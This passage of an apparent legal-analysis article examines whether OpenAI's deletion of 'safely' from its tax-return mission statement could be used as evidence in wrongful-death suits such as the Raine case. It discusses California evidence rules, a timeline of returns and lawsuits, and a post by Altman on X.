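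OpenAI can also use section 3295 of the Civil Code to keep evidence of its profits and financial condition from jurors until they have found it liable and guilty of malice, oppression or fraud. That would make it harder for the families to present the most damaging account, that OpenAI dropped its promise to be unconstrained by financial return while its value rose to hundreds of billions of dollars.

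Section 1151 is a less likely reason for a court to exclude evidence of the deletion. It prevents plaintiffs from using safety measures that a defendant took after an accident to prove negligence or other culpable conduct. For example, a shopkeeper can repair a broken stair without worrying that the repair will count as an admission. Without that protection, people might leave dangerous things unrepaired.

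Deleting a promise of safety differs from repairing a stair because it made ChatGPT no safer, and an earlier deletion would not have made Adam's death less likely. California also has no obvious interest in encouraging companies to remove safety commitments from their mission statements. In any case, the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a case about a defective gearbox, that section 1151 does not apply to strict liability.

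OpenAI has one reasonable argument for applying section 1151. If the plaintiff claims that the word "safely" deceived the public, then the word was the danger and removing it was the repair. The plaintiff's lawyer could hardly call the old promise misleading and then blame OpenAI for withdrawing it. This problem arises only in deception claims, but those are also where the old wording seems most relevant.

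### The dates in Adam Raine's case

The timing of the two tax returns affects what either could prove about Adam's death.

| Date | Event | Mission statement in the latest return |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o | "Safely", from the return for 2022 |
| 13 November 2024 | Altman signs the return for 2023 | "Safely" |
| 11 April 2025 | Adam dies | "Safely" |
| 26 August 2025 | His parents sue | "Safely" |
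| 17 November 2025 | Altman signs the return for 2024, which becomes public that month | No safety wording |

Altman signed the shorter mission statement 18 months after GPT-4o's launch and seven months after Adam's death. To use it as evidence about the model's design, the Raines would have to show that OpenAI changed the wording because it cared less about safety. They would also have to show that OpenAI already cared less in the spring of 2024, and that this affected its testing of the model or the model's instructions on self-harm.

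The return signed in November 2024 seriously weakens that argument. If the form's wording reflects OpenAI's attitude, OpenAI still cared about safety six months after it launched GPT-4o, which is the opposite of what the Raines want to prove. If it doesn't, the deletion doesn't prove anything about safety.

The argument could still succeed if internal documents supported it. An email might show that someone removed "safely" because staff no longer believed it, or because the lawsuits had made the word risky to keep. Jurors could reasonably treat such an email as an admission. The families' lawyers have some reason to look for one, since Altman signed the return only 11 days after seven plaintiffs sued on a single day. But the dates are equally consistent with OpenAI having copied its existing legal mission onto the form. OpenAI could also withhold any confidential legal advice it received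 about the change.

The older wording fits the case much better. It was OpenAI's stated purpose while the company designed, tested and launched GPT-4o, and it remained on file throughout the months when Adam used ChatGPT. The Raines' lawyers could ask Altman on the witness stand whether he considered a one-week safety review a way to "responsibly deploy safe AI technology". That question would probably be the most effective use of the mission statement in any of these trials. Altman's answer might damage his credibility, but jurors would still need other evidence that the review was inadequate and that a better one would have saved Adam.

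The same applies to Michael Lines and Alice Carrier's mother, who sued after OpenAI deleted "safely", because the injuries in both cases happened while the word was still in the mission statement.

Someone injured by ChatGPT after November 2025 could at least say that OpenAI had dropped its promise before the injury. But that person could no longer claim to have relied on "safely" in the current mission statement, and would do better to cite what Altman said about the product. On 14 October 2025, 34 days before he signed the tax return that left "safely" out, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". The Raines' lawyers reproduce the post in their amended complaint, and it had 1.8 million views by then. The post makes a fairly specific claim about ChatGPT's effect on mental health, and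 a parent or a vulnerable user could have read it and believed it.
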